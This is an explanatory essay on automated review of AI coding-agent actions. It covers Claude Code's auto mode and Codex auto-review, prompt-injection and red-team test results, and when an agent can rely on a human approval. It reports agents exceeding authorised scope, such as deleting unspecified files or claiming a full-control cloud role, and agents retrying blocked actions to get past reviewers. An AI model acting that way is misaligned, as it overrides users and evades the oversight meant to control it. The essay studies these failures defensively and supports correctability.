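The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that content and warns the agent if it looks like an attempt to take control. With less information, the reviewing model may have no way to tell whose job the agent is cancelling if the command gives only the job's number.

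By default, the model trusts only the project's folder and the online copies linked to it. It has more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletions, changes that weaken security and attempts to skip safeguards on shared systems. It is supposed to interpret requests narrowly, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

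Anthropic designed the model never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve commands to delete critical folders, such as the user's entire home folder. If Anthropic's servers don't return a decision on an action, Claude Code blocks it, just as a login is refused when the user doesn't answer the MFA prompt.

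### How Codex's auto-review differs

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access, but needs approval for anything beyond that. The user normally gives this approval, but can hand the decision to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews a request but gives the first agent no new permissions.

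| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **What skips the reviewing model** | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| **What the reviewing model reads** | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| **When repeated blocks end the process** | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |
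| **What happens then** | Manual approval returns | Codex interrupts its current work |
| **Is it the default?** | Yes, in most interactive sessions | No |

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

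The reviewing agent's approval rate is 99%, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, but neither rate shows how often bad actions are caught. OpenAI tested that separately on invented cases, and the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by injected text in the most serious categories, or 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included every category. They say that it allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

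A user can override a refusal in Codex, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewing agent then checks the action again, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of block.

### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox works without judging individual requests. If an agent has no network access, it can't send files to a stranger, no matter what it has read or how tired its user is. This protection depends on setting the right limits in advance, and Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new ability has to be configured.

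Badly chosen exceptions can undo the protection. OpenAI warns against allowing every command that begins with "python", but Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done so. OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox slightly to cover common, safe tasks, so that the reviewing agent doesn't repeatedly have to approve them.

A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent with permission to edit a folder can ruin everything in that folder without triggering a review. The best protection against this kind of damage is to make the edits reversible.

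Being able to undo an action reduces the harm from a wrong approval. In the earlier reading example, a wrong approval led to ten hours of lost time and one request in 1,000 was harmful, so careful reading saved an average of 29 seconds per request. If the user could restore the damaged files in five minutes, reading would save about a quarter of a second. The user could then sensibly approve the request unread, so the system might as well proceed without asking.

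Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel, with an undo button afterwards. Silence would then count as approval, whereas an unanswered login request is refused. That is reasonable for moving a calendar entry but not for publishing a document, because deleting the document later doesn't erase what people have already read or copied.

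Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when the agent takes it. A command that discards recent edits does little harm if the user has already saved them in the project's history, but otherwise they may be lost for good. Anthropic now shows the reviewing model whether there are unsaved edits before it decides on such a command.

### Harm in real sessions and in tests

Among the sessions Anthropic flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity the company tested.

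But these are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, and the company doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions they flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with about seven of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its lower percentage.

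The comparison could also be unfair to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more work, the same rate of harm per session would mean less harm per action. Without the number of sessions and actions in each mode, the 6.3% and 2.4% don't show which mode is safer.

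The adversarial tests are easier to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shown Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

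Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had prepared for, so they probably make the new version look slightly better than it is. If the miss rate on the secret attacks also began at 12%, the changes Apollo measured would have reduced it to just under 8%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately hard and that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

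In another test that Anthropic commissioned, a company called Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using auto-review. But auto mode contributed little to the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off. The sandbox and review made more difference for the OpenAI model, because removing them raised the success rate to 19.03%.

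### Objections to automated review

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objects that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The harm from an 11% miss rate depends on how many dangerous commands agents propose. Testers missed 86.4% of the same commands, so agents would have to propose nearly eight times as many before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. If a reviewer caught 60%, agents would have to propose less than four times as many for auto mode to match that reviewer's misses. Automated review does encourage people to run agents more. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four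 sessions running at once, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

An agent can also try again after a block, much as an attacker can send another push request. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 30% after three attempts and 90% after 20. The real chances should be much lower, because the reviewing model will often reject a similar action for the same reason and most agents aren't trying to get past it. But repeated attempts still add risk, which is why Claude Code and Codex limit the number of blocks.

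#### Mistakes the agent and reviewer share

A reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Companies tend to use their own models for both jobs, and Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming agent, has used a single model for both.

In an independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. One was to delete old experiment files, without specifying whose. The agents sometimes exceeded the limits the test's designers had set, and the three models that reviewed their actions approved between 54% and 93% of those that did. The reviewing models also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions.

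For 132 of the 143 excess actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that the action broke. Switching to a stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. Both the agent and the reviewing model lacked a fact that a real user would probably have known, such as whether the agent was allowed to delete a colleague's files.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. With this addition, the reviewing models missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked at most 3% of the permitted ones. The agents also repeated the tasks with the clearer requests and proposed no excess actions in 384 attempts. However, Yang and colleagues had taken the added sentences from the answer key, and ordinary users would leave things out.

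These results support asking the user one question about the limits of a task before it starts, such as "Only your own files?", because the user can easily answer it. But Anthropic says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That reduces interruptions, though it may also remove a question that would have prevented the mistake.

Even with clear limits, the reviewing model sometimes needs access to what the agent has read. Using a common procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewing models missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without the results of earlier commands and 4% with them. Withholding those results protects Claude Code's reviewing model from hidden instructions but makes such mistakes harder to catch.

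Codex made a different error. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had classed as probably not authorised by the user. It usually did so because the actions were reversible or limited in scope, which doesn't mean the user wanted them.

#### Who tests it and who is responsible

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the products they evaluated. Outside companies carried out some of Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic arranged them and reported the results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues have since found much higher miss rates, but on tasks chosen for their ambiguity, while Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. Neither set of results gives the miss rate for everyday use.

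Automated review also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harmful action. Manual approval at least leaves a record that a particular person agreed. When software decides, the user set the task, the employer may have chosen the mode, and the software company wrote the default rules, but no person approved the action itself.

An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is a good working rule for someone who can choose when to use auto mode, as he does when he switches to checking each action himself on live systems. It is less convincing for an employee who has to use settings chosen by someone else. But clicking "approve" is also a poor basis for blame if the person had hundreds of requests to approve and couldn't realistically examine them all.

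Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some of the users Vorwerck interviewed also keep control of anything that reaches other people, and one has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

### The requests that remain

Automated review should leave people with fewer and riskier requests. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful. A reviewing model that blocks 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones would block 89 harmful and about 400 harmless actions. About 18% of the blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 0.1% of all actions. If a person had to decide on the blocked actions, reading each one carefully would be worth the time.

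But this person would never see the 11 harmful actions that the model allowed. In Claude Code and Codex, people don't see most of the blocked actions either, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. They get involved mainly when the agent gets stuck, so automated review replaces their judgement on most actions instead of adding a second check.

When software decides the routine requests, people may not judge the remaining ones any better. In Yan's experiment, the group with automated review had fewer prompts but approved slightly more of the excessive ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for people who decided on every action. They may have taken longer only because the remaining requests were harder, since the model had already dealt with many of the easy ones.

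### What policymakers ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report concludes that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer tasks, and that approval fatigue is already weakening this oversight. It also warns that attackers may wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

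The companion report recommends matching human checks to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing them only as an agent proves reliable. The main report warns that when AI developers use AI to oversee other AI, people may struggle to verify that the oversight works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Outside some uses of biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to confirm each decision, so it leaves room for automated review of routine actions.

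These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

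A programming agent isn't high-risk under the Act just because it can delete files. But a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants would probably have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027, even if a second model reviewed everything the agent did.

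## How far an AI agent should rely on a yes

Even with automated review, some requests still reach a person, and most systems treat that person's yes as permission to proceed. But people who approve by habit say yes to harmful requests as well as good ones, so an agent that had reason to doubt an action before asking may have almost as much reason to doubt it afterwards.

### What one approval is worth

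The likelihood ratio of an approval measures how well a yes separates good requests from harmful ones:

*R* = P(yes | good request) / P(yes | harmful request).

If someone approves 90% of good requests and 30% of harmful ones, *R* is 3. If they approve everything, *R* is 1 and their yes is no evidence that a request is good.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the effect of a yes:

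odds of harm after a yes = odds of harm before it / *R*.

The odds of harm are the chance that the request is harmful divided by the chance that it is good. Suppose an agent finds a strange instruction in a document and estimates a 30% chance that following it would do harm. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A yes with an *R* of 3 divides these odds by 3, to 0.14, which is a 12.5% chance of harm.

The table applies the formula to routine command prompts, using Anthropic's figures, and to two of the request designs that Hossain and colleagues tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

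| | Good requests approved | Harmful requests approved | *R* | Chance of harm after a yes, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine command prompts | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 28% |
| Conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 20% |
| Best layout | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.5 | 11% |

The row for routine prompts is only an illustration, because it combines the 97% from Claude Code's users at work with the 86.4% from paid testers. But even if the testers had approved every harmless prompt, *R* would have been 1/0.864, or 1.16, and a yes would still have left a 27% chance of harm.

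The other two rows come from a single experiment, so they are easier to compare, but only 20 people used each design. Sampling error alone means the true ratio for the best layout could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 5. When Yan's participants decided on every action, they approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excess ones, which gives an *R* of 2.3.

A yes divides the odds of harm by *R* = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of harmful requests that the person catches and *f* is the share of good requests that the person refuses. *R* can't exceed 1/(1 − *c*), so a yes from someone who catches only half of the harmful requests at best halves the odds of harm, and only if that person never refuses a good request. For a yes to cut the odds tenfold, the person has to catch at least 90% of harmful requests, and people in experiments with agents have not come near that rate.

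A yes to a routine prompt barely changes the odds of harm, so what a cautious agent should do depends largely on how likely it thought harm was before asking. If an agent won't act on more than a 10% chance of harm and starts at 12%, its estimate will still be nearly 11% after the user approves. It might as well have refused without asking, or asked a question whose answer would change its estimate more.

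### An answer from memory

"Did you send this?" may be such a question, because the person only has to remember what they did. The closest evidence is about fraudulent logins. Cisco Talos reported that users accepted 5% of push attacks. If we use that rate and assume that people confirm 95% of the instructions they did send, *R* is 95/5, or 19. A yes then lowers the probability that the person didn't send the instruction from 30% to about 2%.

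That estimate is too optimistic if the agent can keep asking. Under the formula for repeated requests, someone with a 5% chance of wrongly confirming each request has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The real sender will almost certainly confirm at least once too, so *R* falls from 19 to about 2.5, and the chance of harm after a yes is 15%.

The 5% figure is for whole attacks, which can include several requests, so a single request may be more reliable than that. Microsoft's figure for a first request is 1%, which would give an *R* of 95, but *R* would drop to about 10 if the agent could ask ten times. With either figure, a yes loses most of its value when the agent can ask repeatedly.

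How the question reaches the person matters just as much. Suppose one in five attackers who forge an instruction can also answer for the victim, for example by taking over the same mailbox. Those attackers always say yes. In the other cases, the victim answers and wrongly confirms 5% of the time. A forged instruction then gets a yes 24% of the time, and *R* falls from 19 to 4.

### Why a no is stronger evidence

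A refusal also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a no when the request is harmful divided by the probability of a no when it is good. The agent multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio. For routine prompts, the two probabilities are 13.6% and 3%, so the ratio is about 4.5. If the agent starts with a 30% probability of harm, a no raises it to 66%, while a yes lowers it only to 28%. People who approve nearly everything usually have a reason when they refuse, because refusing means breaking a habit.

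This figure is less reliable than the one for a yes because it depends heavily on the borrowed 3%. If the testers had refused 10% of harmless prompts rather than 3%, the ratio for a no would have been only 1.4.

Hossain and colleagues' results avoid that problem. Their best layout made a yes much more informative than their conventional prompt did. The evidential value of a no was about 5.4 with both, because people using the new layout refused more requests of both kinds.

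A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval, so an agent should remain suspicious when a user refuses a routine prompt and then approves it. Together, the two answers raise a 30% suspicion to about 63%, but a system that records only the latest answer would treat the action as safe.

### Two approvers

Asking two people helps a great deal if they judge separately. With the best layout, each person approves 24.2% of harmful requests, so two independent people would both approve about 6%. One person's yes has an *R* of about 3.5, so their joint yes has the square of that, about 12.6, which reduces a 30% suspicion to 3%. But both would approve only 74% of good requests, compared with 86% for one person.

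If the second person agrees only because a colleague has already approved, the second yes adds no information. If they do this half the time and judge for themselves the other half, the joint ratio is about 5.3, closer to the ratio for one approver than for two.

Having people approve independently can't make up for careless approval either. If each person's approval has an *R* of 1.12, about 20 people would have to approve a routine command separately to reach a combined *R* of ten.

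Using software as one of the approvers doesn't guarantee that the approvers' mistakes are independent. The testers and Anthropic's reviewing model had never conferred, but they tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 that the model allowed, the testers approved 110. Once the model has allowed a command, the *R* of a tester's yes can't be higher than about 1.05, so the agent should ignore that yes almost entirely.

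Two approvers are most likely to judge independently when they answer different questions from different information. A finance director knows whether she ordered a change to a supplier's bank details, and the supplier knows its own account number, so neither can answer by copying the other.

### Rules for yes, no and silence

These ratios suggest some rules for an agent, or for the software around it.

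Once an agent has a clear answer, it shouldn't ask the same question again in the hope of a different one. It also shouldn't ask other people, such as one manager after another, until somebody agrees.

**An agent should never repeat a refused request.** The person who refused can reopen it if they change their mind or refused by accident. The agent can make a new request if its proposal is materially different, but it should show what has changed and that the person refused the earlier version. It also mustn't get the same result another way. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around restrictions by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

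**An agent should treat silence as refusal.** When it asks "Did you send this?", no reply is somewhat suspicious, since most people finish their own logins. When it asks "May I do this?", the user may just be at lunch. In both cases nobody has authorised the action, so it shouldn't happen. The agent can leave the request where the user will find it and get on with other work, without sending more notifications.

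**Use a channel the requester doesn't control.** The agent should take the contact details from the company's own records, not from the doubtful message.

**An agent should ask for more than a yes when an action can't be undone.** The extra step should be one that a person answering by habit is likely to fail, so a second tap wouldn't help much. When people had to retype a software publisher's name, the *R* of their decision to install rose from 1.03 to about 1.9. That is still weak evidence, so the agent should also look for a second source that could expose the mistake.

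### The bank-details order

Suppose the accounts agent receives an email in the finance director's name, telling it to change a supplier's bank details. The next invoice is for £20,000. The agent estimates a 25% chance that somebody forged the email and a 5% chance that the director sent it because a fraudster had fooled her. That leaves a 70% chance that the request is legitimate.

The agent messages the director's registered phone instead of replying to the email. It names the supplier and the time of the order and asks whether she sent it.

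If she says no, the agent leaves the details unchanged and alerts the security team. It also ignores any second email saying that she pressed the wrong button. If she really did, she can sign in to the company's system and make the change there.

If she doesn't answer, the details stay as they are. The agent pays the other invoices and holds this one.

If she says yes, the chance of a forged email falls from 25% to just under 2%, assuming the 95% and 5% used above. But the chance that a fraudster fooled her rises slightly, from 5% to 6.6%, because a director who has been fooled will confirm as readily as one who hasn't. The total chance of paying the wrong account is now about 8%, which lowers the expected loss on the invoice from £6,000 to about £1,650. Asking her again won't reduce it further.

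The company may never recover a payment to a thief, so the agent asks for a second check besides the director's yes. A colleague phones the supplier on the number in an old contract and asks for its account number. If the supplier's answer is about as reliable as the director's, a matching number reduces the chance of a wrong payment to about 0.5% and the expected loss to about £95. The company might reasonably accept that risk, or also hold the first payment for a day.

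These probabilities are invented, and a real agent's estimates would be rough. Changing them would affect the amounts more than the order of the steps. To choose the order, the agent needs to know only that the director can't vouch for the account number and that a payment is hard to reverse.

### Whether a careless yes settles the matter

Suppose the director confirms the order in two seconds while boarding a train, then tells the agent to pay without waiting for the call to the supplier. She has the authority to decide, but people disagree about whether the agent should obey.

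On one view, approval is an exercise of authority. Someone has to make the final decision, and the company gave that authority to the person approving the payment. She may know something the agent doesn't, and she is entitled to take a risk that the agent wouldn't. If the agent can set her decision aside because she seemed hurried, it has taken over the decision, and it can justify doing so again whenever it dislikes an answer. The company would also find it harder to say who was responsible for a payment.

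An agent's suspicion can also be wrong. The calculation above starts from a figure of 30%, and an agent that overestimates harm would resist sensible orders even if its arithmetic were correct.

On the opposing view, an agent should treat an approval as binding only if it shows what the person wants. A programmer who taps "approve" on a command without knowing that it will delete a database hasn't decided to delete it. Treating the tap as final would let anyone who can write a misleading prompt act with the programmer's authority.

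The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Someone who believes in deferring to authority has no reason to obey a thief who has the director's phone, because the thief has no authority. An approval also applies only to what the person approved. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the entire cloud account. Blocking that attempt denied the user nothing they had asked for.

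The real disagreement is over whether an agent should act on a yes from the right person, who saw the right request but answered without thinking. Low values of *R* are evidence that many people answer this way, but they can't settle the question, because a person may have a right to make careless decisions about their own affairs. That argument is weaker for the director, who is spending her company's money, and weaker still when a mistake would harm strangers.

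### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI argues that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. A model that overrides careless approvals would raise a smaller version of this problem, because it would need some view of what a careful person would have chosen.

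Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A user's yes therefore can't authorise an action that the developer has ruled out. Anthropic similarly lets organisations add rules to Claude Code that block an action even when their own staff ask for it.

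OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Both sides of the dispute can find support in the new text.

The Spec warns against models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, which matters to anyone who treats approval as evidence. Mowshowitz reports that a model should check with a person who might not endorse their own request on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent very similar to the accounts agent, which pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. It also reports that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.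 By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't treat approval of one payment as permission to make the next.

Those who treat approval as authority can point to the Spec, which limits how the model may act on its doubts. The model can raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a mistake and then letting them make it. The revised Spec also lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling an action's side effects, which they couldn't do before.

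Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. This difference in emphasis doesn't settle what an agent should do after a hasty yes.

The Spec's example doesn't settle this either. Almost everyone would agree that an agent should ask about changed bank details, but it is harder to decide how far the agent should rely on the director's answer. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also admits, in a line that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

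### Doubting a yes only by waiting

One compromise is to let an agent doubt a yes but limit how it can act on that doubt. It may wait, ask a better question, or take a reversible step such as saving a payment as a draft. It may not do something else it thinks the person would prefer. It must obey a "no" or a "stop" at once, without estimating whether the person meant it.

In the director's case, the agent could hold the payment and tell her that nobody has checked the account number with the supplier. It couldn't pay the old account instead or cancel the order on her behalf.

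An agent should treat a yes and a no differently mainly because mistakes about them do different amounts of harm. Suppose that obeying a mistaken stop wastes ten minutes and ignoring a genuine one wastes ten hours. The agent should then obey any stop with more than about a one in 60 chance of being genuine. People also most need to stop an agent when its judgement has gone wrong, and an agent that used that judgement to decide which stops to obey might ignore the one that mattered. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's Spec requires models to remain correctable and not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

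#### Stalled work

Making an agent wait can keep it from finishing legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues had their monitor block uncertain actions as well as violations, and one agent completed 83% of harmless tasks when the monitor had full records, but 77% when parts of the record were missing. They suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person, with a plain statement of what is missing, so that legitimate work can continue.

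That suggestion takes more of the user's attention. If an agent doubts two approvals in a session and each further question takes 33 seconds, the median time for the best layout, the user loses about a minute. If it doubts 40, the user loses 22 minutes and will probably start approving the further questions by habit too.

An agent that could keep raising doubts would also have a veto over any decision. It could wear the user down with repeated questions, much as a push-bombing attacker does with repeated prompts. Limiting the agent to one further question per action would prevent this, provided the question gives the person new information. If they still say yes, the agent should either proceed or hand the action over for them to carry out. Claude Code's auto mode already hands over the action when a user wants to send code outside. The director could then pay the invoice herself after a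 delay of a few minutes.

Waiting sometimes causes harm. If a server is exposing customer records, it exposes more of them while an agent checks an order to shut it down. A company that uses agents for such work has to decide beforehand which actions the agents should take on a single yes.

#### Obstruction

People who want to block an agent's work can also exploit a rule that it must wait whenever it has any doubt. A fraudster who can't get an agent to pay the wrong account might still plant enough suspicious text to make it hold every payment to the supplier's real account. The supplier then goes unpaid, and annoyed staff may switch off the checks that blocked the fraud.

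Attackers can also exploit an agent that obeys every stop. The agent shouldn't treat "stop all payments" on a web page as an order, any more than it should "send all payments", because neither came from a principal. A message from a colleague's account that might be stolen is harder to deal with. The agent should pause first and check afterwards, because pausing wrongly is likely to do less harm than continuing wrongly, and it should require stronger proof to restart than to stop. If the stop turns out to be false, the agent can ignore further ones from that account until someone has secured it, so that the attacker can't halt work again as soon as it resumes.

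A genuine stop can also come from someone with an ulterior motive. For example, an employee might halt an agent to keep a damaging file from an auditor. The agent should still pause, but the stop should be recorded under the employee's name, and someone with more authority should be able to lift it.

Stopping immediately can leave a task half done, with some files moved to a new folder and others not. But an agent allowed to finish "safely" could use that permission to justify almost anything, so it should take no new step and report what is incomplete. The person can then choose whether to finish the move or reverse it. If even a short pause would do damage, developers need to build in safe stopping points before anyone runs the agent.
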